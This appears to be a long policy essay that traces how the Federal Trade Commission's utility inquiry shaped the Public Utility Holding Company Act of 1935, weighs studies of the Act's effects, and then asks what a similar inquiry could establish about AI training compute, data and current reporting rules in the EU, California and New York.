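Pérez-González examined what happened to the operating companies. The data cover 291 companies with 94 percent of the industry's assets, and include 2,754 annual observations between 1937 and 1960. In 1935, 86 percent of these companies belonged to a holding company. By 1955, the share was 41 percent among those whose ownership Pérez-González could still trace, and 93 companies had left a group and become independent.

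Simply comparing these 93 with the rest would be misleading, because a holding company might have sold its worst utilities or its best ones. To avoid this problem, Pérez-González measured how scattered each group was, using the share of its companies that were at least 500 miles from the parent in 1935. The Act generally let a holding company keep only one connected system, so scattered groups had to give up more of their properties. Companies in the most scattered third of groups were 2.9 times as likely to become independent as those in the least scattered third.

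Pérez-González then used this measure to predict which companies would become independent, and checked whether their performance changed between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. The main estimates use 179 companies:

| Measure | Estimated effect of independence |
|---|---|
| Operating return on assets | Up 3 to 4.2 percentage points, from an average of about 9.3 percent |
| Output, including output adjusted for inputs | Up about 25 to 35 percent |
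| Energy lost | Down 2.2 percentage points, or about a fifth |
| Price of electricity | No consistent change |

The output estimates are imprecise, and Pérez-González says the true efficiency gain could be below 10 percent. The productivity gains came mostly from utilities that were above average before the breakup. Weaker utilities became more profitable but not clearly more productive.

Utilities separated from holding companies that had fought the Act in court later charged less and became more efficient. Pérez-González takes this as evidence that these holding companies had been protecting profits they made at customers' expense. This finding comes closest of any in this research to confirming the Commission's claim about rates, but it applies only to the groups that went to court.

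The method assumes that distance affected these companies only through the breakup, which may not be true. Electric Bond & Share, for instance, was based in New York and had utilities in Texas, Arkansas, Idaho and Washington. If demand in such places grew unusually fast after the war, the utilities' plants would have run closer to full capacity and looked more productive under any owner. Pérez-González adjusted for differences among companies and states, and the gain in productivity remained, though some of the increase in output reflected larger companies.

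Other laws were changing at the same time. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Pyramids of America*, identified more than 50 large pyramidal groups in the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, only about a fifth of which consisted mainly of utilities. Groups in other industries also shrank after 1937, although the Holding Company Act did not apply to them. Kandel and colleagues attribute this partly to a tax, introduced in 1935, on dividends paid between companies. Because the tax applied at every level of a pyramid, a 10 percent rate would reduce $100 passed up through three companies to $72.90.

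This makes it risky to credit the Holding Company Act with everything that happened to utilities after 1935. Pérez-González's comparison avoids much of the problem because the tax applied to near and distant subsidiaries alike. But if scattered groups also tended to have more layers, the tax would have hit them harder, and some of the problem would remain.

### Losses for shareholders and gains in productivity

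Mahoney and Pérez-González can both be right, because they measured different things at different times. Suppose a utility in a holding company group charges its customers $2 million a year more than it could if it were independent, and pays its parent $1 million a year more than the parent's services are worth. The utility's shareholders are $1 million a year better off than they would be without the parent. A law that ended both practices would lower the value of their shares, even though the parent was overcharging the utility and customers would save $2 million a year.

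Timing could also explain the results. Investors in 1935 were guessing at the effects of a law that the companies were certain to fight, and most of the breakups came after the Supreme Court upheld this part of the Act in 1946. An investor who wanted an 8 percent annual return would have paid only about 32 cents in 1935 for a dollar of extra profit due in 1950. Moderate gains that far off could easily have affected share prices less than the disruption investors expected first.

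Holding companies may also have become less useful as the economy developed. Kandel and colleagues point out that business groups can help their members where outside markets for capital, managers and equipment work badly, and that this advantage fades as those markets improve. A small utility might have needed a holding company to find engineers and sell its bonds in 1910 but could do both on its own by 1955. Pérez-González's production data begin in 1937, too late to test this.

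## Whether the record produced the laws that followed

The record did more to shape the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 than to make Congress pass it. The Commission sent the Senate monthly reports from 1928, yet Congress passed no law on utility holding companies for seven years. By the time it acted, the country had gone through a stock market crash, the collapse of Samuel Insull's companies and two elections that Democrats won by large margins. The evidence for the record's influence is mainly in the Act's wording and contents.

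### The abuses listed in the Act

The U.S. Congress gave its reasons for regulating holding companies in section 1(b) of the *Public Utility Act of 1935* (1935). It declared, on the basis of "facts disclosed by the reports of the Federal Trade Commission", that the companies' practices harmed or could harm investors and consumers. Supporters had made the same argument while the bill was pending. Rutledge (1935), a law school dean and future Supreme Court justice, said in May that the bill did "not represent snap judgment", because the Commission and other bodies had investigated for more than five years.

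Several practices that the Commission condemned in part 73-A, its volume on law and recommendations, reappear in section 1(b) of the Act, and each has a matching rule later in the Act. The table below compares them. It draws on the extracts that Purcell read to Congress and on Kent's (1993) summary of the Act's provisions in *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, a history from the US government's energy statistics agency.

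| Practice in part 73-A | Finding in section 1(b) | Rule in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the most property with the least investment | Control through a "disproportionately small investment" | Simpler groups, with no more than two layers of holding companies |
| Charging utilities more than services cost or were worth | Excessive charges for services, construction and equipment | Services at cost |
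| Loans within a group on terms that hurt the utilities | Transactions without arm's-length bargaining | No loans from utilities to their parents |
| Write-ups and fictitious profits | Securities based on "fictitious or unsound asset values" | Advance approval of new securities by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

The list in section 1(b) does not mention the industry's publicity campaign, but the Act barred holding companies from giving money to candidates and parties and required them to report their lobbying.

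People also moved from the inquiry to the SEC, which enforced the Act. Three of the SEC's first five members came from the Federal Trade Commission in 1934. Robert Healy had been the inquiry's chief counsel, and James Landis and George Mathews had been members of the Commission until that June. A fourth SEC member, Ferdinand Pecora, had run a separate Senate investigation of Wall Street. These appointments gave the SEC people who knew the evidence, but they do not show that the evidence had persuaded Congress.

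The citation in section 1(b) is also weaker proof than it looks. The same sentence cites a House committee's investigation and facts "otherwise disclosed and ascertained". Some people had called the section a "stump speech", but lawyers thought it necessary because the Supreme Court wanted Congress to state clearly why it had jurisdiction, according to *Regulation of the Holding Company under the Federal Public Utility Act* (Stokes and Mathews, 1935), an address that Mathews gave two months after the Act became law. The drafters therefore had good reason to cite the most authoritative evidence available, whatever had led members of Congress to vote for the bill.

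### From the Smith scandal to the Insull collapse

The abuses were publicly known before the inquiry began. Cudahy and Henderson reprint a warning that Samuel Ferguson, the president of the Hartford Electric Company, published in a trade magazine in 1926, two years before Resolution 83. He described speculators who bought utilities at high prices, put them into a holding company and sold its securities to the public before "the bubble is punctured".

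Cudahy and Henderson also trace the resolution to a political scandal. During the 1926 Senate primary in Illinois, Insull gave $125,000 in cash to the campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the state commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him. Senators George Norris and Thomas Walsh used the affair to attack what they called the power trust, and Cudahy and Henderson treat the inquiry as the result. The scandal probably also explains why the Senate asked about spending on elections. If the same campaign against the power trust led to both the 1928 inquiry and the 1935 Act, the fact that the inquiry came first does not show that it caused the Act.

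The collapse of Insull's companies gave that campaign far more support. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had been buying large blocks of Insull shares. To keep control, Insull added two more holding companies to the top of the group, Insull Utility Investments and then, in September 1929, Corporation Securities Company of Chicago. In 1930 he agreed to buy Eaton's holdings for $56 million. The purchase required $20 million from New York lenders, secured by shares in the two top companies. As share prices fell, the lenders demanded more collateral, and by the end of 1931 both companies had pledged their entire portfolios.

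The electric business itself held up fairly well during the Depression. Its revenue fell by 6 percent, compared with 63 percent for manufacturers. But a small decline can ruin a company with heavy debts. Suppose a group of utilities collects $100 million a year, spends $60 million on operations and owes $36 million in interest and preferred dividends, leaving $4 million. If revenue falls by 6 percent and costs do not change, the group is $2 million short.

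Franklin Roosevelt attacked the "Insull monstrosity" in the 1932 presidential campaign. Democrats won the presidency and both chambers of Congress that year, and after the 1934 elections they held more than 70 percent of the seats in each. Cudahy and Henderson conclude that reform of the industry was "a forgone conclusion by 1932". Some reform was probably inevitable by then, but by their own account the 1935 bill came close to defeat, so the form it would take was still undecided.

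The House had ordered its own investigation in the session that ended in July 1932. Its counsel, Walter Splawn, directed the work, and the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce published *Relation of holding companies to operating companies in power and gas* in six volumes. Congress would therefore have had a substantial study of the industry even if the Senate had never passed Resolution 83. That study might have been poorer, though, because Splawn's staff could draw on everything the Commission had already printed.

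### What the Commission proposed and what Congress chose

The Federal Trade Commission's *Utility corporations, summary report to Senate* (1935) reached the Senate on January 28. According to Kent, the Commission told Congress that it could tolerate holding companies or suppress them, but that it should suppress all of them if it suppressed any. In case Congress preferred to regulate them, the Commission suggested four methods, ranked by importance, and said that Congress could combine them.

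| The Commission's proposals, in order | What Congress did in 1935 |
|---|---|
| Heavy taxes on holding companies and their profits | Nothing in the Act, though a separate law taxed dividends between companies in all industries |
| Direct prohibition of abuses | Bans on loans from utilities to their parents, service fees above cost and political contributions |
| Compulsory federal licenses | Registration with the SEC, followed by continuing supervision |
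| Optional federal incorporation | Nothing |

Congress therefore adopted the second proposal and something close to the third. Registration was milder than licensing because a company registered by filing papers and did not have to qualify first.

Congress departed most from the Commission's advice in breaking up holding companies. The Commission had advised against suppressing some holding companies and sparing others, but Congress did almost exactly that. A holding company could keep utilities that formed one connected system and generally had to sell the rest. This rule closely followed the advice of the National Power Policy Committee, officials whom Roosevelt had appointed in the summer of 1934. In a passage that Cudahy and Henderson quote, the committee called for "the elimination of unnecessary corporate complexities" and of properties that did not fit into an economically and geographically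 integrated system.

Representative Sam Rayburn of Texas and Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana introduced their bills on February 6, nine days after the Commission filed its summary. The summary came too late to have guided much of the drafting, although the drafters could have used the earlier volumes. Roosevelt told Congress in March that the bill contained many of the committee's recommendations.

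Congress then took more evidence. According to Purcell, the House committee heard about 50 witnesses over 33 days. The Senate committee heard 21 witnesses over 11 days. The Senate hearings, which the U.S. Congress published as *Public utility holding company act of 1935* (1935), ran from April 16 to April 29. Together, the House and Senate hearings filled more than 3,400 printed pages. Congress still needed them after seven years of investigation, partly because members were now considering a specific remedy. Ledgers that showed what a holding company had charged for a service could not show what would happen to its shareholders if it had to sell half its properties.

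### The "death sentence"

Opponents of the bill called its breakup provision the "death sentence". In May, Rutledge described a bill that would dissolve nearly all interstate holding companies by 1940, except integrated systems that could prove they were needed. The Senate voted 56 to 32 for a version with a deadline of January 1, 1942. The House removed compulsory dissolution and left the companies under SEC regulation.

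The final Act was a compromise. Section 11(b)(1) required the SEC to limit each holding company to a single integrated system, and section 11(b)(2) required it to remove unnecessary layers and unfair distributions of voting power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006) quotes the definition of an integrated electric system. The system's plants and lines had to be connected or capable of connection, and a single operator had to be able to run them together economically. The system also had to be within one area or region and small enough for local management and effective regulation.

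For example, suppose a New York holding company owned neighboring utilities in Ohio and Indiana and a third in Texas. It could probably keep the first two if one operator could run them together efficiently, but it would have to sell the Texas utility. That utility would keep serving its customers, which is one reason "death sentence" was a misleading name.

Even this compromise needed a scandal to pass. Cudahy and Henderson write that the bill seemed close to defeat in the summer of 1935. A special Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama then subpoenaed utility executives and their correspondence. It found that one executive had hired Western Union to send a congressman a thousand phony telegrams against the bill, supposedly from his constituents in a small Pennsylvania town. Soon afterward, Roosevelt had the votes to pass the bill.

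The Commission's volumes on propaganda may have made the telegrams look like part of a long pattern, although nobody has shown that the volumes changed a vote. The Commission had spent years studying the industry's efforts to influence opinion, while Black's committee took only weeks to find something that affected the bill's chances. Black was investigating an ongoing campaign against a bill that members were about to vote on, and some of them had received the telegrams.

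### Fifteen years of enforcement and a slow repeal

The companies challenged the Act in court, in 58 cases by Kent's count. Electric Bond & Share, which had already fought the Commission over its ledgers, asked the courts to strike down the whole statute. The government limited the case to the duty to register, and the Supreme Court upheld that duty in March 1938, 31 months after Roosevelt signed the Act. Most holding companies waited until 1938 to register, according to Purcell.

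The breakup provisions took much longer. The North American Company controlled more than 80 corporations, including railroads, coal mines and amusement parks as well as utilities. The SEC ordered it to keep only the Union Electric Company in Missouri and sell the rest. North American argued that this took its property without just compensation. In April 1946 the Supreme Court ruled for the SEC and declined to replace Congress's judgment about corporate structure with its own. Another decision later that year, in a case American Power & Light brought, removed any remaining doubt.

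The record may have been more useful in court than it had been in Congress. A court can more comfortably defer to lawmakers who have published years of evidence and listed their findings in the statute. But the companies sued anyway, and the litigation over section 11 lasted longer than the inquiry. The reorganizations were nearly complete by 1950, 22 years after Resolution 83. Cudahy and Henderson cite an estimate that three of the largest groups, which had controlled about half the country's electric generation, became some 45 regional, state and local utilities.

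Once the breakups were over, the Act gradually lost its importance. GAO's *The Force of the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, a 1977 review by Congress's auditors, found that changes in the SEC's enforcement policies had greatly reduced the Act's effect. By 1981 only 12 holding companies were still registered. The SEC recommended repeal in 1982, and in 1995 its staff worried that rules for "the problems of a different era" were keeping utilities from adapting to a changing industry.

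Congress exempted the owners of some independent power plants from the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 in 1978 and 1992, then repealed the Act in 2005, effective February 8, 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents warned that holding companies might again use utilities to support their other businesses. The replacement law has no rules on the size or location of a holding company's utilities, but it still lets federal and state regulators see holding company records that bear on a utility's costs. State regulators lacked that access in the 1920s.

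### Comparing four laws

If Congress needed the record to legislate, we would expect it to have waited for the Commission's conclusions before passing related laws. The dates of four laws from the 1930s give a rough test of this.

| Law | Related Commission report | Gap | Other pressure for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, May 1933 | Summary on electric and gas companies, January 1935 | Law came 20 months before the report | The crash, the Insull collapse and Senate hearings on Wall Street |
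| Holding Company Act, August 1935 | The same summary | 7 months after the report | All of these, plus the House investigation and the lobbying scandal |
| Robinson-Patman Act, June 1936 | Final report on chain stores, December 1934 | 18 months after | A campaign by independent merchants |
| Natural Gas Act, June 1938 | Final report on natural gas, December 1935 | Almost 30 months after | A gap in the states' power over interstate sales |

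The Securities Act shows how fast Congress could move without a finished inquiry. The House debated it for five hours and passed it unanimously. Pecora had spent the first three days of his Senate hearings that February on the Insull collapse, and members of Congress cited Insull in the debate. One congressman said that such a law would have saved thousands of people "who today shudder at the mention of Insull's name".

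However, the Securities Act was a simpler law. It required companies to publish certain facts before they sold new securities, but the government could not block a sale on the grounds that the terms were unfair or the company had too much debt. Lawmakers could require disclosure while knowing little about service contracts or write-ups, but they needed to know much more to ban particular loans within a holding company group or to require services at cost. The comparison covers only two laws, but it suggests that a scandal can be enough for a general disclosure law, while a detailed record matters more for rules on specific transactions.

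The seven years between the start of the inquiry and the Holding Company Act are harder to interpret. The record may have had little effect until a crisis made people care about it. Or lawmakers who wanted a strong bill may have been waiting for the final recommendations, in which case the inquiry partly caused the delay.

The record's influence is easier to isolate for natural gas because no collapse like Insull's came between the report and the law. The Federal Trade Commission's final report listed 16 principal abuses, and its 1936 annual report reprinted them. The opening section of the Natural Gas Act cites the Commission's reports under Resolution 83. The Act put interstate pipelines and wholesale gas prices under the Federal Power Commission, which had gained similar powers over electricity in 1935.

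The law matched the list of abuses only in part. Five of the 16 abuses concerned pipelines, wholesale distribution, prices at the city gate (where a pipeline delivers gas to a local distributor) and profits on sales between related companies. The new regulator could deal with most of those. Four concerned waste, excessive drilling, control of gas fields and purchases from producers, and Congress mostly left production outside the Act. The other seven were financial abuses such as pyramiding, stock manipulation and excessive fees. The 1935 Act already covered some of these, but its definition of a gas utility included only companies that distributed gas at retail. Mathews, who now had to enforce that definition, saw no obvious logic for leaving out pipelines.

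Congress also had a reason independent of the inquiry to regulate gas. In 1924, three years before the *Attleboro* decision on electricity, the Supreme Court had ruled that states could not set the wholesale price of gas from another state. Lawyers could have identified that regulatory gap from the ruling alone. The Commission's evidence that prices varied widely from city to city gave Congress a better idea of what the gap cost, and it is reasonable to credit the record with some influence on the Act.

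The chain-store inquiry gives weaker support. The Senate ordered it in 1928, the same year as the utility inquiry, and Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act 18 months after the final report. The Act restricted the special prices that manufacturers gave large buyers such as grocery chains. But a lawyer for the wholesale grocers' association wrote the first draft, and small merchants would have wanted such a law whatever the Commission found. The Commission's own 1936 summary of the Act lists its sponsors in Congress and does not mention the chain-store inquiry.

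The Robinson-Patman Act also shows how Congress can write a law when private companies hold important facts. Suppose a manufacturer charged a chain 90 cents for an item and an independent shop $1. Once the Commission had established an unlawful difference in price, the manufacturer had to justify it, for instance by proving that it cost 10 cents less to serve the chain. The Commission explained that the seller necessarily had the relevant facts. Congress also left part of the fact-finding until after the law passed. It let the Commission limit quantity discounts on particular products, but only after an investigation and a hearing.

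### Better conduct before the Act

Some evidence suggests that exposure changed the industry before Congress did. Mathews told students in October 1935 that standards of utility financing had recently improved, following the Commission's investigation "and the collapse of many financial structures". Time compared the electric industry to a "penitent rake" who reforms more violently than anyone else. Early in 1933 the National Electric Light Association, which had run the propaganda campaign, announced that it would dissolve, and the companies replaced it with the Edison Electric Institute. A critic in Cudahy and Henderson's account said that the industry had changed only its appearance.

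The inquiry's effect cannot be separated from that of the collapse. After 1931 few investors would have bought shares in a new pyramid, so promoters may have behaved better only because they had no opportunity to behave badly. Mathews said he could not predict what would happen when those opportunities returned, and he did not believe self-regulation would be enough. Companies knew the public could read their Securities Act filings, yet the filings still revealed practices that deserved severe criticism. The telegrams of 1935 suggest that the industry's political habits had changed even less than its financial practices.

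### What investors lost in the meantime

Between September 1929 and April 1936, 53 holding companies with more than $1.6 billion of securities held by the public went into receivership or sought bankruptcy relief. Purcell, the source of these figures, also counted companies that defaulted on interest and then asked investors to accept new terms. The last row shows the position at the end of 1938.

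| | Holding companies | Their operating companies |
|---|---|---|
| Receivership or bankruptcy | 53, with over $1.6 billion of public securities | 36, with $345 million |
| Default, then a plan to change or extend the debt | 23, with over $530 million | 16, with $154 million |
| Preferred stock with unpaid dividends | $1,169 million out of $2,083 million | $412 million out of $1,508 million |

The $1.6 billion is the amount investors held, and they did not lose all of it. Cudahy and Henderson cite Arthur Taylor's study of Insull's group, which found that the public owned $2.647 billion of its securities in 1932 and had lost $638 million, or 24.1 percent, by 1946. At that rate, the loss on $1.6 billion would be about $386 million. The true figure was probably higher, because Taylor's total includes securities of Insull's operating companies, which lost very little.

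An earlier utility law could have prevented only some of these losses, since it could not have prevented the Depression. Many of the pyramids already existed when the inquiry began. Breaking them up in 1930 or 1931 would have forced companies to sell utilities when few buyers had money, and investors might have lost even more.

Court delays would also have reduced the benefit. If Congress had passed the same Act in February 1929, a year after Resolution 83, and the companies had resisted it for as long as they later did, the Supreme Court would have upheld registration in September 1931 and the breakups in September 1939. The first ruling would have come only seven months before Insull's Middle West Utilities went into receivership. The Court might also have struck down the Act altogether, because it took a narrower view of federal power before 1937.

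Such a law would have had little chance of passing in 1929 anyway. Cudahy and Henderson argue that politicians avoid restraining an industry during a boom, when restraint would be most useful. Before the collapse, Insull told a reporter that a disastrous slump for electric utilities was "practically inconceivable", and many investors evidently agreed.

The most preventable losses came from what companies did after the inquiry started. Insull created Corporation Securities 18 months after the hearings opened, sold its bonds and preferred stock to the public, and then borrowed to buy out Eaton. A temporary ban on adding holding companies to an existing group, or on borrowing to buy shares within it, might have stopped both the new company and the borrowing. Congress could have written such a ban without knowing what every service cost or how much of a plant's book value was a write-up. The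 ban would have blocked some useful expansion, and it would not have helped people who had already bought into the older pyramids.

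## What an inquiry could establish about compute and training

A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute requires someone to measure each run, whereas Congress could have banned new holding company tiers in 1929 without measuring anything. Much of that work would resemble the utility audits, because chip purchases, hours of use and electricity consumption leave records at more than one company. Examiners could probably establish how much compute a developer bought, and what it ran, about as reliably as the Federal Trade Commission established service fees. Tracing training data would be harder, and inferring what a model can do from the amount of compute would be harder still.

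### Two estimates of one training run

An examiner can estimate a run's compute from the model or from the hardware. The first method multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that the model processed in training. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data gives:

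6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method counts what the chips could have done, as in the earlier example of a 100-day run. Suppose the developer used 20,000 of the same chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, again at 40 percent of their peak speed, a share that engineers call utilization:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 million = about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is about 16 percent higher than the second. Small errors in the inputs could explain the gap, so an auditor should not assume that anyone lied. The estimates would agree if the run had lasted almost 35 days, if utilization had been 46 percent, or if the model had processed 17.3 trillion tokens. The auditor would also ask whether every parameter was active, since many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation.

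An inquiry would also need to establish which number format the chips used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip about 53 percent higher in an 8-bit format than in the usual 16-bit one. An examiner who assumed the wrong format would miscalculate the amount of compute even from accurate invoices.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces examples of both methods from the European Commission's guidelines for AI developers. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies utilization of about 49 percent. But by the formula, a model that small would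 have needed roughly 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, more than five times the data in the 200-billion-parameter example. Perhaps utilization was much lower, or the chips spent part of the time on other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

### Records that would explain the gap

| Record | Who has it | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and leases | Developer and chip supplier | The number of chips and their peak speed |
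| Cloud bills | Developer and cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long |
| Power use | Data center operator and electric utility | Whether the site was busy on the dates claimed |
| Job logs | Mainly the developer | Which run used the chips, how many tokens it processed, and its utilization |

An inquiry could use power records as a rough check on a developer's chip use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 20,000 chips would use about 16 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If a developer with that many chips used half as much electricity, it probably did not run all of them for the whole month. But the inquiry could not tell from power records whether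 the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

Examiners need the job logs to determine utilization. Without them they would have to guess, and Denain and Wu assume a range of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training. In the example, that range puts the run's total between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so examiners could not tell whether it had crossed the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

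An inquiry could check a developer's accounts against those of its suppliers. OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The check is weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory because their parent companies own large numbers of chips, and no outside supplier bills the laboratories for that capacity.

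It may also become weaker at Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's move from buying cloud services toward leasing equipment for its own data centers, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A fixed rent shows how much capacity a developer has, but not how the developer used it. The utility examiners had a similar problem with Electric Bond & Share's blanket fee.

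Spending is an unreliable measure of compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter of 2026, largely because it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Leases also spread costs over several years, so two developers doing the same work could report different expenses. An inquiry should therefore ask for chip-hours as well as spending.

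### What developers already have to report

| Measure | Compute threshold | What developers report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order and 2024 proposed rule | 10^26 operations for a model, 10^20 a second for a cluster | Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department | Order rescinded, rule never adopted |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Compute estimates to the European Commission, and a public summary of training content | In force |
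| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Filed disclosures and published safety documents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The United States came close to having a federal register of large training runs. President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defense, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have required developers to report on large models and large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).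 Companies would also have had to answer the department's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes.

The two thresholds were fairly consistent with each other. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. But President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and FR Tracker, a website that follows federal regulations, still lists the rule as a proposal whose comment period closed in October 2024.

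The European Union collects the most direct evidence on compute. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets that threshold or the developer expects it to, and must give its compute estimate and method, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Officials who know which method the developer used can check the estimate with the other one. Developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models on grounds such as the size of the data set, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

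The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, as the European Commission (2025) restates in its guidelines. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the training data for generative AI systems they offer to Californians, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Neither the summary nor the documentation would let a reader trace a particular piece of text to its source.

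In the two state laws, compute mainly determines who has to comply. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law's main duties concern safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports and incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. A developer can comply without giving the state a list of its training runs.

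New York first planned to cover models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At 40 percent utilization and Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $104 million to $208 million, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. If the price fell to $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $69 million and the law would not cover it.

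Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It dropped the cost test and followed California. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could still ask for compute figures.

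Both state laws are at some risk of federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Under these rules, the Commission in Brussels would receive a compute estimate for the example run, and no American authority would.

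### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers already know a good deal about the total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI combines financial reports, company disclosures, customs records and its own studies of data centers. Its *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) found that the record for the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

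It is harder to work out who uses the chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies within the range.

| Developer | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
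| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. They are widest for Google and Meta because outsiders do not know how those companies divide their chips among their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other products. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, expressed as electrical power.

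The number of chips in operation is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes three months to enter service. The difference of 4 million is as large as its upper estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined.

Securities law has recently provided better evidence. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement for its planned public sale of shares, a kind of filing that dates from the Securities Act of 1933. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion and that it spent $6.8 billion on compute, including $4.1 billion for research and training. The audited revenue in the filing was $4.6 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

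The compute estimate is harder to judge. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, the filing shows compute and infrastructure expenses of $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's total would then require spending of $2.4 billion in the last quarter, compared with an average of about $1.5 billion in each of the first three. That increase is plausible for a company growing so quickly, but these figures do not show whether the split between research and customer use was right.

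Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing omits Anthropic's payments to each cloud supplier, the number of tokens its models processed for customers, and how much of its contracted capacity is already in use. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more, and point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average prices and average production costs under common definitions. Investors would benefit if AI companies had to do the same. A safety regulator would still lack figures for individual training runs, and a developer that never sells securities to the public would not have to file.

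### What only the developers know

Outsiders estimate training compute mostly from models companies have released. Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce released models, accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, failed jobs and models the companies never released.

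The estimates are imprecise and cover only three companies, but they suggest that a threshold for individual models applies to a small part of what developers do. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on this other work in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and only 10 percent utilization, that would buy about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the American threshold. A developer could spread that compute over many runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP without releasing any of the models or exceeding the threshold.

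An inquiry could use compulsory process to obtain a complete list of training runs, including those that failed and those that produced models only the company's staff use. A failed run may matter for safety if it failed because the model behaved unexpectedly. Internal models matter because a company may rely on one for months before the public learns it exists. The inquiry could also require each developer to report how many chip-hours went to final training, other research, internal use and customers. Companies might classify these hours differently, as utilities did with their accounts, so the inquiry would have to define the categories first.

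The origin of training data is the hardest of these facts to establish. Examiners could request the inventory of data sets, the licenses, the web crawler logs, and the bills from outside data suppliers. They could also check the inventory by sampling documents. If 10 percent of the documents came from other AI models, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 7 and 13 percent, provided examiners could recognize them.

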